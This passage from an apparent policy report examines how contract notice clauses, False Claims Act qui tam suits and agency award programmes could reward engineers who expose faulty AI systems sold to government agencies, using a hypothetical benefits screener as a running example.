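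Another gap is that the contract's duties may not apply to the supplier that caused the problem. Lawyers call passing contract terms on to subcontractors "flow-down". GSA's March draft made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even one that was not a subcontractor. The June draft had separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

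Nvidia had argued for this during the consultation. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is reasonable for a developer that publishes a free model and doesn't know who uses it. It works less well when a developer sells a model for government use but the contractor runs it on its own servers. The developer may discover a serious fault in the model but have no duty to give notice under the clause, because it never handles the claimants' data. The prime contractor remains responsible to the agency, but it can't report a fault nobody has told it about. An engineer at the developer would see the fault, but the developer would not have breached any obligation.

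The mandatory disclosure clause covers only subcontracts that exceed the size and length thresholds for prime contracts. A firm with a $400,000 subcontract to clean the training data would have no direct duty under the clause. However, a prime contractor that learned of fraud by that firm would have to disclose it.

### An illustrative notice clause

An agency could close much of this gap with one contract term. The wording below is an example and would need legal review before use. It follows the structure of GSA's March draft but covers AI system failures as well as security failures.

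> **Notice of AI incidents (illustrative)**
>
> (a) Trigger. The Contractor must give notice if the AI System:
>
> (1) causes serious harm to a person, or wrongly denies a benefit or service to ten or more people for a common reason;
>
> (2) operates outside limits that the agency approved in writing; or
>
> (3) misses an error rate set in this contract by more than two percentage points in a monthly random sample of at least 1,000 decisions.
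>
> Events with a common cause are one incident. Notice is due even without a breach of computer security.
>
> (b) Deadline. The Contractor must send a first notice within 72 hours of discovery, with the facts it has by then, and a full report within 15 days of discovery. Discovery occurs when anyone whose work includes running, testing or supervising the AI System first has good reason to believe that an event in paragraph (a) has occurred.
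>
> (c) Recipient. The Contractor must send both to the Contracting Officer and to the agency office responsible for AI oversight. Neither replaces a disclosure to the inspector general under FAR 52.203-13.
>
> (d) Flow-down. The Contractor must include this clause in every agreement with a company that designs, supplies, hosts, changes or tests any part of the AI System. That company must notify the Contractor and the agency at the same time. A model supplier must also give the Contractor 30 days' notice of a new version. If the Contractor uses a model without such an agreement, it must test each version before use.
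>
> (e) Logs. From discovery until one year after the full report, the Contractor must keep the relevant inputs and outputs, the model version and settings, test results, and messages about the incident.

The two-point margin in the trigger is meant to prevent false alarms. A screener with a true error rate of 3 percent would exceed 5 percent in a monthly sample of 1,000 less than once in a thousand months, while one with a true rate of 9 percent would exceed it almost every month. The common-cause rule prevents a separate report for each wrong letter. The harm trigger is harder to apply because the contractor has to judge what counts as serious, so the agency could add examples suited to its work.

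The deadline is a compromise between speed and completeness. The Aerospace Industries Association told the government that reporting cyber incidents within 72 hours would be difficult and costly, and asked for 30 days. At 10,000 claims a month, the benefits screener would make about 90 wrong decisions in 72 hours and 900 in 30 days. A short first notice lets the agency suspend the system while the contractor works out the cause. The notice need not take much staff time, though the full report would take longer. PolicyRisk's *DoD Urges Quick Cyber Incident Reports from Defense Contractors* summarises a Pentagon estimate of about 16,000 responses a year under its cyber reporting rules, at roughly 25 minutes each.

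The definition of discovery affects the engineer most. Without it, a contractor could say that it discovered the problem only when a senior manager accepted the result, perhaps weeks after the engineer's email. Under this wording, the 72 hours start when the engineer finishes the sample. A contractor concerned that junior staff make mistakes can say in its first notice that it is still checking.

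A report is harder to ignore when it goes to two recipients. The contracting officer can withhold payment or order a repair, but may also have pushed for the purchase and be reluctant to hear that it has gone wrong. The March draft also required a report to the government's cybersecurity agency, which makes sense for an intrusion but adds little when an AI system misreads disability records.

The flow-down paragraph would meet the most resistance. A large model developer may refuse special terms for one $20 million contract, and a small contractor has little power to insist. GSA could press harder because it buys for many agencies. When the contractor downloads a model under a public licence, there is no supplier to bind, so the duty to test each version serves as a fallback.

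The March draft required contractors to keep logs for 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That could be too short for a benefits appeal, and a fraud investigation may take years. The illustrative clause adds the model version and settings because the error may be impossible to reproduce without them. Storing logs for longer increases the privacy risk to claimants, whose personal information they contain, so the agency should restrict who can read them.

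### Applying the rules to the benefits case

Suppose the agency bought the screener, which runs on a large language model, through a GSA contract after 19 October, and the contract sets a maximum error rate of 3 percent. The engineer finishes a sample of 1,000 decisions on a Monday. The next $833,000 invoice is due to go out on Friday of the following week.

The contractor has breached the performance term whatever the cause of the errors. If a new model version caused them, the GSA clause gives the contractor seven days, until the following Monday, to tell the agency. That duty probably does not apply if the errors came from a change in claimants' circumstances. The cyber rules require nothing in either case. The mandatory disclosure clause becomes relevant if someone finds the old test file and it contradicts the certificate, or if managers knowingly send an invoice that misstates the system's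 performance.

If the contract included the illustrative clause, the first notice would be due on Thursday. The 9 percent result would require a notice, and so would the batch of denials if at least ten people lost benefits for the same reason. If Thursday passed without a notice, the engineer could prove the breach with a dated copy of the sample and the agency's confirmation that it had received no notice. That is much easier than proving what someone believed when they signed the original certificate. An invoice sent the following week that didn't mention the problem would raise the question of fraud.

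## Rewards for suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating the government. Congress passed it during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent suppliers. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to submit one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A model supplier that never bills an agency may therefore be liable if it lies to the prime contractor about its model and the contractor's invoices are false as a result.

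Lawyers call the private person who brings a qui tam suit the relator. The benefits engineer could earn several million dollars by suing as a relator with a test file as evidence.

### From complaint to payment

The relator's lawyer files a complaint in federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the contractor can read it, and gives the government a copy with the supporting evidence. The complaint must describe the fraud in detail, including who made the false statement, when, and which invoices it affected. The benefits engineer would need the certificate, the original test results and the billing dates. Waiting is risky because the Act bars a second relator from bringing the same case while the first is pending. If two engineers separately find the test file, the one who files later may get nothing.

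The seal lasts 60 days, but the court can extend it for good cause, as Judge Willett (2026) explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, and it often lasts for years. The Justice Department uses the time to investigate, and it can demand documents and sworn testimony. It then decides whether to join the case and take the lead. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, which in an AI case could mean paying statisticians to recheck thousands of decisions.

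The government can also end a suit that it declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported breaches of the trial rules to managers and then to the US drug regulator, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued under seal in January 2021. The government declined to join, and Jackson continued alone. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, with Judge Willett writing that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

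The government could also seek to dismiss an AI whistleblower's suit. An agency that has publicly championed a system may not want a relator's lawyers questioning its staff about it. The government must notify the relator and the court must offer a hearing, but the relator cannot veto the dismissal.

In a May 2026 memo, the Justice Department set out a faster review for suits about fraud on benefit programmes that states run with federal money. According to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the department aims to review these suits within 60 days, or 120 at most, and will then let the relator proceed, investigate further or seek dismissal. Factors that favour letting the relator proceed include harm to beneficiaries, concealment and a scheme that is neither novel nor complex. If a state agency had bought the benefits screener with federal funds, the engineer's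 suit might qualify for the quick review, but a dispute over an AI error rate would probably count as novel.

A successful relator normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The share within each range depends largely on how much the relator contributed. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. An engineer who ran an honest but poor test should be safe from a reduction, but one who proposed falsifying the result would not be.

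A relator also receives a share only if the complaint alleged the fraud for which the government recovers money. Gibson Dunn describes a former convoy driver who accused a military contractor of several kinds of fraud in Iraq. The government joined the case and settled other claims for more than $13 million, so the driver received no share. The Fifth Circuit then held that without a share he could not recover his legal fees either. An engineer who alleges only a false test certificate could likewise lose both the share and the fees if the government settles over a separate billing fraud.

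### How much relators receive

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Part of the rise comes from data miners, who have no inside knowledge and search public records for signs of fraud. Gibson Dunn reports that they have filed more than 45 percent of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024. They would have little chance of discovering that a contractor had misstated an AI system's error rate, because the evidence is in the contractor's files.

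The table uses the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. The last column divides relators' shares by the settlements and judgments in qui tam cases.

| Period and agency | Qui tam suits filed | Settlements and judgments in qui tam cases | Relators' shares | Shares as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, all agencies | 980 | $2.63 billion | $479 million | 18 |
| Fiscal 2025, all agencies | 1,297 | $5.34 billion | $330 million | 6 |
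| Fiscal 2025, Defense Department cases | 41 | $534 million | $24 million | 5 |
| October 1986 to September 2025, all agencies | 18,253 | $60.97 billion | $9.96 billion | 16 |

Relators receive their shares only when the government collects the money, so the 6 percent figure for 2025 does not mean the Act's 15 percent minimum was breached. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes large judgments still on appeal, including a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company. In cases the government had declined to join, judgments and settlements totaled $2.29 billion that year, but relators received only $44 million.

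Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the over $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025. Suits about defence purchases are far rarer than health care suits, and the Defense Department was the main agency in only 3 percent of the year's new qui tam suits. Lawyers and investigators therefore have much more experience with cases about false diagnoses than with cases about false software tests.

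Since 1986, about 87 percent of qui tam recoveries have come from cases that the government joined or otherwise pursued. The figure is high partly because the government can pick strong cases, so it doesn't measure how much the government's lawyers add. The government's decision to join is still a good early sign for the relator, even though it lowers the relator's share of the recovery.

### Proving that an invoice was false

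A relator must prove falsity, knowledge and materiality. Falsity is harder to prove when the failure is statistical. If a contract lets a screener get 3 percent of claims wrong, the relator must show that the error rate exceeded 3 percent in the period the invoice covered, because one wrongful denial does not make the invoice false.

The engineer's sample of recent decisions shows a 9 percent error rate, but it is weak evidence about an invoice from a year ago, when the contractor may have used another version of the model. If the contractor kept its logs, an expert can sample decisions from each month and work out when the error rate rose. If it deleted them, the relator may be able to prove only that the most recent invoices were false.

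A contractor could blame a slightly high error rate on chance. A screener with a true error rate of exactly 3 percent would still show 4 percent or more in about 4 percent of monthly samples of 1,000 decisions. The benefits contract avoids this dispute because it sets the limit on the measured rate. Even without that term, a result of 9 percent would be far too high to explain by chance.

Whether a fraud claim succeeds can also depend on how a certification is worded. In *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit* (2026), relators alleged that Detroit had used the wrong pickup window in performance reports on transport for disabled people. The city had agreed in its contract to comply with federal rules. Gibson Dunn reports that the Sixth Circuit held that this agreement was a promise about the future and could not support a fraud claim. Under that reasoning, a false March test result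 could support a fraud case, but a broken promise to keep the error rate below 3 percent probably could not. An agency can protect itself by requiring each invoice to state the error rate for the month just ended.

The Supreme Court has also held that an invoice can mislead by what it omits. *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned a Massachusetts mental health clinic that billed the state's Medicaid programme for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The clinic did provide the sessions, but its bills implied that the staff were qualified. The Court held that such a half-truth can be a false claim if the company makes specific representations about what it supplied and hides its failure to meet an important requirement. An invoice for "claims screening, version 4" could therefore mislead if the contractor had quietly gone back to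 version 3, but an invoice that only requested $833,000 would be harder to challenge.

### What the contractor knew

The Act covers companies that know a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. They don't have to intend to defraud the government, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. A contractor would therefore not be liable for an honest but careless test, though it would face a much greater risk of liability if it kept billing after seeing the engineer's larger sample.

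Vague specifications once gave companies a stronger defence. Some courts had held that a company was not liable if its lawyers could find a reasonable reading of an unclear rule under which the claim was true, even if nobody at the company had believed that reading at the time. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), a case about the prices that pharmacies reported to government health programmes. It held that the test is what the company believed when it made the claim.

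Suppose the benefits contract limits "errors" to 3 percent without defining the word. The screener wrongly denies 2 percent of claims and wrongly approves 7 percent. The contractor says only the denials count as errors. If its staff had used that definition since the project began, the belief may have been honest and the fraud case could fail. But if an email from the time reads "we're at 9, the contract says 3, don't send them the approvals", the argument would do little to help the contractor.

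Warnings from the agency can also be evidence of what a company knew. In *United States ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales* (2026), a relator accused a drug manufacturer of misreporting its lowest prices by refusing to combine certain discounts. The company had written to the regulator asking it to change its wording so that the company would not have to combine them. According to Gibson Dunn, the Fourth Circuit treated that letter, together with the regulator's later guidance, as grounds for inferring that the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it. An AI contractor would create similar evidence if it asked an agency to relax an accuracy requirement, did not get the change, and then billed as if it had.

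### Whether the falsehood mattered

A falsehood is material if it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar*, the Court made this a demanding test and wrote that the Act does not punish "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations". A contract that makes a requirement a condition of payment helps the relator, but does not by itself prove materiality. Evidence that the government usually refuses to pay over similar breaches helps more. If the government pays in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

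This last point could hurt an engineer who tells the agency early. If the agency learns of the 9 percent rate and pays the next five invoices anyway, the contractor will argue that accuracy never mattered to the agency. The agency may have had little choice, since switching off the screener would leave caseworkers to process 10,000 claims a month by hand. The contracting officer could reduce the problem by writing to the contractor that the agency objects to the error rate and is paying only to keep the service running. Under a Minnesota bill from April 2026, payment with knowledge of the fraud would not by itself decide materiality under that state's own false claims law, Gibson Dunn notes.

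Vague specifications are especially damaging here. If a contract asks only for "high accuracy", the contractor can say that 91 percent is high, that it honestly thought so, and that the agency would have specified a figure if the exact one mattered. The GSA clause's "reasonable efforts" standard has a similar weakness. A better contract would state a maximum error rate, how to measure it and how much the price falls if the system exceeds it. The price reduction would show that accuracy affected payment and give the court a way to calculate the loss.

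### Cybersecurity settlements

The closest precedents concern contractors that misdescribed their computer security. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold agencies gene-sequencing machines whose software had security weaknesses. It also alleged that the company had too few staff and systems for product security and falsely claimed to follow recognised standards. Illumina paid $9.8 million, according to the department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the suit and received $1.9 million.

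An AI case could closely follow the Illumina case because the problem there was in the product the agencies bought, whereas the other defence cases mostly concern the contractor's own networks. The government also maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* agrees that this makes a case easier to bring, but adds that the absence of a breach should affect whether the government can prove any loss. An AI vendor that claimed to follow a recognised testing standard while running no tests could face a similar suit before its system had harmed anyone.

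The following settlements all rewarded insiders:

| Organisation and date | Allegation | Settlement | Relators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University, October 2024 | Failed to meet security requirements in defence and NASA contracts | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| MORSE Corp, March 2025 | Lacked required controls and reported an inflated security score | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
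| Illumina, July 2025 | Sold machines with software weaknesses and misstated compliance | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | Lacked required protections and submitted a false security score | $875,000 | $201,250 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | Stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards and lacked required security plans | $13 million | $2.35 million |

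The relators in the table received between 18 and 23 percent. The relator in the ILC case, which covered contracts with the Army, NASA and the Missile Defense Agency, was the company's former cybersecurity director (Starks 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*). Smaller cases bring much smaller rewards. A former quality-control manager at a machining firm received $65,291 (Justice Department, *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*), which may not cover a year's lost salary.

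Two of the cases, like the benefits certificate, concerned a reported number. SecurityWeek reported that the whistleblower in the MORSE case alleged the company had inflated its assessment score. MORSE had given the Pentagon a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant told the company in 2022 that the correct score was minus 142, but MORSE did not update it for almost a year. In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that a score of 98 was for a fictitious computing environment, not a real system that held defence data. An AI contractor could similarly certify test results for a large, expensive model and then run a cheaper one for the agency.

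The Justice Department has continued to bring these cases. In June 2026 it announced a $507,144 settlement with a Navy contractor (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*, 2026), and in September it announced one with Honeywell Aerospace for just over $2 million (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*, 2026). But settlements resolve allegations without a ruling on liability, so they show what companies will pay to end a case but don't answer the hard questions about proof. Security standards are also more precise than most AI specifications, so an investigator can check whether a firm wrote a security plan much more easily than whether a model was accurate enough.

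### Cases about software tests and AI

Older cases show that the Act can apply to a company that cheats on a test. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold software for patient records, paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had gained a required certification by deception. The test used a small set of drug codes, and the government alleged that the company had typed those codes into its software instead of building the ability to retrieve any drug code. The AI equivalent would be training a model on the questions in an agency's acceptance test. The case also shows how a supplier can cause false claims without submitting any itself. The company's customers, mostly doctors, claimed federal payments for using certified software without knowing about the alleged deception.

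Cases over test results can also arise outside software. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests for federally funded roads and submitted data copied from earlier reports. Gibson Dunn's summary of large settlements and judgments from the first half of 2026 includes this case but none concerning a faulty AI product.

An appeals board found that a contractor in a payment dispute may have used AI to falsify financial documents (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). That case involved AI as a possible tool for fraud rather than a complaint about an AI system the government had bought. A closer comparison is Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies over the error rate the company advertised for its hospital AI software. However, the state relied on consumer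 protection law, and the company paid no penalty.

The first False Claims Act case over an AI product would therefore probably involve an ordinary lie, such as a copied test result or a concealed change of model. A relator who had to persuade a court that 9 percent was too high would be making a much less familiar argument.

### What the benefits engineer could receive

Suppose the contractor knew from the start that the error rate was 9 percent but certified 3 percent. The contract cuts the price by 5 percent for each percentage point above the limit, so the agency should have paid 30 percent less, a reduction of $6 million on the $20 million contract.

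Tripling the $6 million loss gives $18 million before penalties. If the government joins the case, the engineer's share of 15 to 25 percent is worth $2.7 million to $4.5 million. If the engineer wins alone, the share rises to 25 to 30 percent, worth $4.5 million to $5.4 million.

Penalties add little. They range from $14,308 to $28,619 per false claim, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, so penalties for 24 false invoices would total between $343,000 and $687,000. The government cancelled the inflation increase for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Railroad Board Freezes Penalties After Losing Inflation Data*. Penalties matter more in health care, where a company may send the government thousands of small bills.

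Most successful cases settle, often for about twice the loss. The Justice Department has traditionally left penalties out of settlements, although Gibson Dunn notes that it included them in a discrimination case in April 2026. The table shows how the reward changes with the facts, with penalties excluded from the first three rows.

| Outcome | Recovery | Share if the government joins | Share if it declines |
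|---|---|---|---|
| False from the start, judgment for three times the loss | $18 million | $2.7–4.5 million | $4.5–5.4 million |
| False from the start, settlement for twice the loss | $12 million | $1.8–3 million | $3–3.6 million |
| Honest at first, false from the tenth invoice, judgment | $11.25 million | $1.7–2.8 million | $2.8–3.4 million |
| 24 false invoices but no provable loss, judgment | $343,000–687,000 | $52,000–172,000 | $86,000–206,000 |
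| No false claim | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These figures are before tax and the lawyer's fee, which is often a third or more of the reward. The money can also take years to arrive. Lenore's suit against Illumina was fairly quick. It began in September 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*, and settled almost two years later. Relators sued the contractor Fluor in 2013, and a jury reached a $15 million verdict against it in March 2026.

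If the contract had no price schedule, the two sides could dispute the $6 million figure. The engineer could argue that an unreliable screener was worth nothing, so the loss was the whole $20 million. The contractor could reply that the system still got 91 percent of claims right and saved the agency more in staff time than it cost.

The engineer's reward could also depend on the kind of error, with wrongful approvals earning more than wrongful denials. At 10,000 claims a month, the rise from 3 to 9 percent means 600 extra wrong decisions. If each one wrongly approved a $500 payment, the agency would lose $7.2 million over two years, and the engineer, as relator, could try to add that to the loss. If each one wrongly denied a $500 payment, the agency would save that amount at the expense of claimants, who could be left unable to pay their rent. The contractor might ask the court to subtract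 that saving from the agency's loss.

A whistleblower who reports a near miss may receive no reward. For example, an AI system in a veterans' hospital might recommend ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a nurse might notice just before giving the injection. An engineer at the contractor might then trace the error to a fault that could affect hundreds of patients. If the contractor tested the system honestly, disclosed what it knew, met every term of its contract and billed correctly, there is no false claim and no loss, so the engineer has no recovery to share. By contrast, in March 2026 three manufacturers and their chief executive agreed to pay $10.5 million over allegations that they had overcharged the Air Force and Navy for welding tables. A relator who exposes such overcharging can qualify for a reward even if the tables have no defects.

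The engineer's position would change if the contractor learned of the fault and then certified to the hospital that the system had no known safety defects. The danger to patients would be the same, but the invoices that followed might be false.

### The constitutional challenge

The future of these rewards also depends on whether private people may constitutionally sue for the government, which is disputed. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, brought a qui tam suit that accused medical companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to increase payments from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the suit, becoming the first judge to hold the Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional. Her ruling drew on doubts that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had expressed in an earlier case, according to Miller Chevalier's *Eleventh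 Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

Critics argue that a relator exercises significant federal power without the formal appointment that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires of officers. The relator chooses whom to accuse and what to allege, and can pursue the case for years after the government has declined to join. Critics also cite the clauses that vest executive power in the President and require the President to see that the laws are faithfully carried out. They argue that a President cannot be responsible for enforcing the law if private parties can sue in the government's name.

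Defenders reply that a relator has no government post, salary or staff, and that the role ends with the case. They add that the first Congress passed several laws with qui tam provisions, which suggests the founders saw no conflict. Critics answer that an old practice can still be unlawful. Defenders also stress the government's power to take over or dismiss a suit. The *Jackson* decision strengthens that argument, though it does so by confirming how easily a relator can lose a case.

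The Eleventh Circuit vacated Mizelle's ruling on 1 September 2026. The hearing had focused mostly on control, but the court ruled on the narrower ground that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position, as Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* explains. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected constitutional challenges to the provisions, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

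The unanimous decision left the arguments about presidential power unresolved. The court sent them back to the district court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026), so Mizelle will have to consider them unless the Supreme Court takes the case first. Four of the nine justices would have to agree to hear it, and three have already shown interest in the issue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*.

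Other courts may decide sooner. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* notes that in March 2026 the Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal of the $1.64 billion judgment against it. That appeal raises the same constitutional questions. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that another challenge has reached the Fifth Circuit, where the Justice Department has intervened to defend the law.

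Relators can still file suits, including in Florida. If the Supreme Court struck down the qui tam provisions, the government could still sue dishonest contractors itself, but engineers would lose their right to a share under the Act. The government would probably lose a good deal of money too, since qui tam cases produced more than three-quarters of the 2025 total. An engineer who files now may wait years for a result, and the law could change in the meantime. That risk is probably lower if the government joins the case, because the objection that a private person is exercising executive power is weaker when government lawyers are in charge.

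## Awards paid by agencies

An award programme would survive a Supreme Court ruling against qui tam suits, because it does not rely on private lawsuits. A person sends a tip to an agency, and the agency alone decides whether to investigate and what penalty to seek. If the tip leads to a large enough penalty, the agency pays the person a share of the money it collects.

Sending a tip to an agency is much easier than starting a lawsuit. The benefits engineer could send in the old test file and the certificate without drafting a complaint that a judge might reject for lack of detail. But the engineer would have no control over what happened next. If the agency dropped the matter, the engineer could not continue alone, as a relator can, and could only try a different agency.

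### The securities programme

In 2010, Congress created an award programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The programme pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the subject. It is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, as the engineer's sample of decisions would.

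After an action passes the $1 million threshold, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest, and the commissioners then issue a final order. The process can take years, and a tipster who misses the notice can lose the award.

The total award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses and documents, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing.

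For smaller cases, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent. The presumption applies when the maximum award would be no more than $5 million, which corresponds to about $16.7 million in penalties, and the whistleblower has done nothing that would count against them. In other cases the SEC weighs several factors:

- An award can rise if the information was significant, the whistleblower helped investigators, the violation was still harming investors, or the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system.
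- An award can fall if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or profited from it, or interfered with internal reporting.

The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025 and four for involvement in the misconduct. It did not reduce any for interference.

The amounts vary greatly from year to year. In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm. The total fell to about $60 million for 48 people in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reported that it rose to more than $158 million in 65 awards in the year to September 2026. The average was therefore about $5.4 million per person in 2024, $1.3 million per person in 2025 and $2.4 million per award in 2026. A few very large awards can greatly change these averages, since the largest in the programme's history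 was $279 million.

Most people who claim an award do not receive one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, nearly six times the number it rewarded. Common reasons were that investigators had never received the claimant's information or had not used it. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, around 12,000 of them from two people.

Awards also depend on how actively the agency enforces the law. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and monetary relief to about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline. Awards come years after tips, so the effect on whistleblowers may not be visible yet. Smoak thinks the SEC has become "more stingy" with awards but still strongly supports the programme.

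The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has a similar programme with the same threshold and percentages. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reports a group of awards that matches the SEC's total for the year. In November the agency awarded about $11 million more to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

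The SEC's programme applies to AI contractors mainly when they deceive investors. If the benefits contractor were a small listed company and told shareholders that its screener had a 3 percent error rate, the engineer might have a case. At a company with $10 billion in revenue, one $20 million contract would probably be too small to matter to shareholders. The threshold for awards can also exclude cases about false AI claims. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000, which was too little for an award.

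### The vehicle safety programme

The vehicle safety programme is the closest existing model for AI incidents because it pays for reports of danger. Congress created it in December 2015 and assigned it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls and seek civil penalties from carmakers. Employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can qualify. Their information must concern a defect, a failure to meet safety standards, or a breach of the duty to notify or report, and the problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. As at the SEC, the sanctions must exceed $1 million and the award is 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects.

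NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* describes the agency's first award, which concerned certain Hyundai and Kia engines whose internal parts could break, making the car stall and sometimes causing a fire. A Hyundai employee in South Korea raised concerns inside the company and was rebuffed, then brought documents to NHTSA's office in August 2016. NHTSA kept the employee's name confidential, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identifies him as Mr Kim.

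NHTSA opened two investigations in May 2017. Over the following years, Kim gave several interviews explaining how the Korean parent company made decisions about quality, which NHTSA would have struggled to learn from outside. The agency concluded that both companies had known of the defect before they recalled the cars. The companies settled in November 2020 and paid $81 million in January 2021. In November 2021, more than five years after Kim's first visit, NHTSA awarded him the maximum 30 percent, or $24.3 million.

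The settlements added up to $210 million, but most of that was not cash:

| Part of the settlements | Hyundai | Kia | Total | 30 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the government | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million | $24.3 million, awarded |
| To be spent on safety data and testing | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million | $16.8 million, only if the government later collects the money |
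| Deferred while the companies comply | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million | $21.9 million, undecided unless the government collects the money |

Kim argued that the safety spending should count too, which would have raised the award to $41.1 million. The government had received enough cash to pay that amount, but the award would have taken 51 percent of it. NHTSA refused because the law allows at most 30 percent of money collected. According to Mayer Brown (2024), NHTSA's later rules also exclude safety spending, deferred amounts and restitution.

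The same rule could sharply reduce awards for AI incidents. After the benefits screener fails, the most useful remedy may be to make the contractor retest it and recheck every denied claim at its own expense. If a regulator accepted $5 million of such work and a $1.5 million fine, a whistleblower would receive at most $450,000. Counting the repair work would raise the maximum to $1.95 million, but that is $450,000 more than the fine, and the agency would have to find the difference. A fund that pools penalties from many cases would help. The SEC pays all its awards from such a fund, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025.

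An award under the programme is a share of a penalty, so a dangerous defect alone does not lead to one. NHTSA penalised Hyundai and Kia over late recalls and inaccurate reports. If they had recalled the engines promptly and described the fault honestly, there would have been no penalty for Kim to share, even though the cars would have been just as dangerous before the recall. The programme works because carmakers have a legal duty to report safety defects, and hiding a defect breaches it.

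In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by the AI company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An employee whose tip had led to that penalty might have received between $150,000 and $450,000.

Congress gave the Transportation Department 18 months to write rules for the programme, but there were still none when NHTSA announced Kim's award (Schweller, 2021, *Hyundai Whistleblower Receives First Ever Auto Safety Whistleblower Award*). The agency could pay him only because the 2015 law expressly allowed awards before the rules existed. It published the final rules, *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act*, in December 2024, nine years after the law passed. Mayer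 Brown notes that they cover all former employees. It is unclear whether NHTSA has paid any awards since Kim's.

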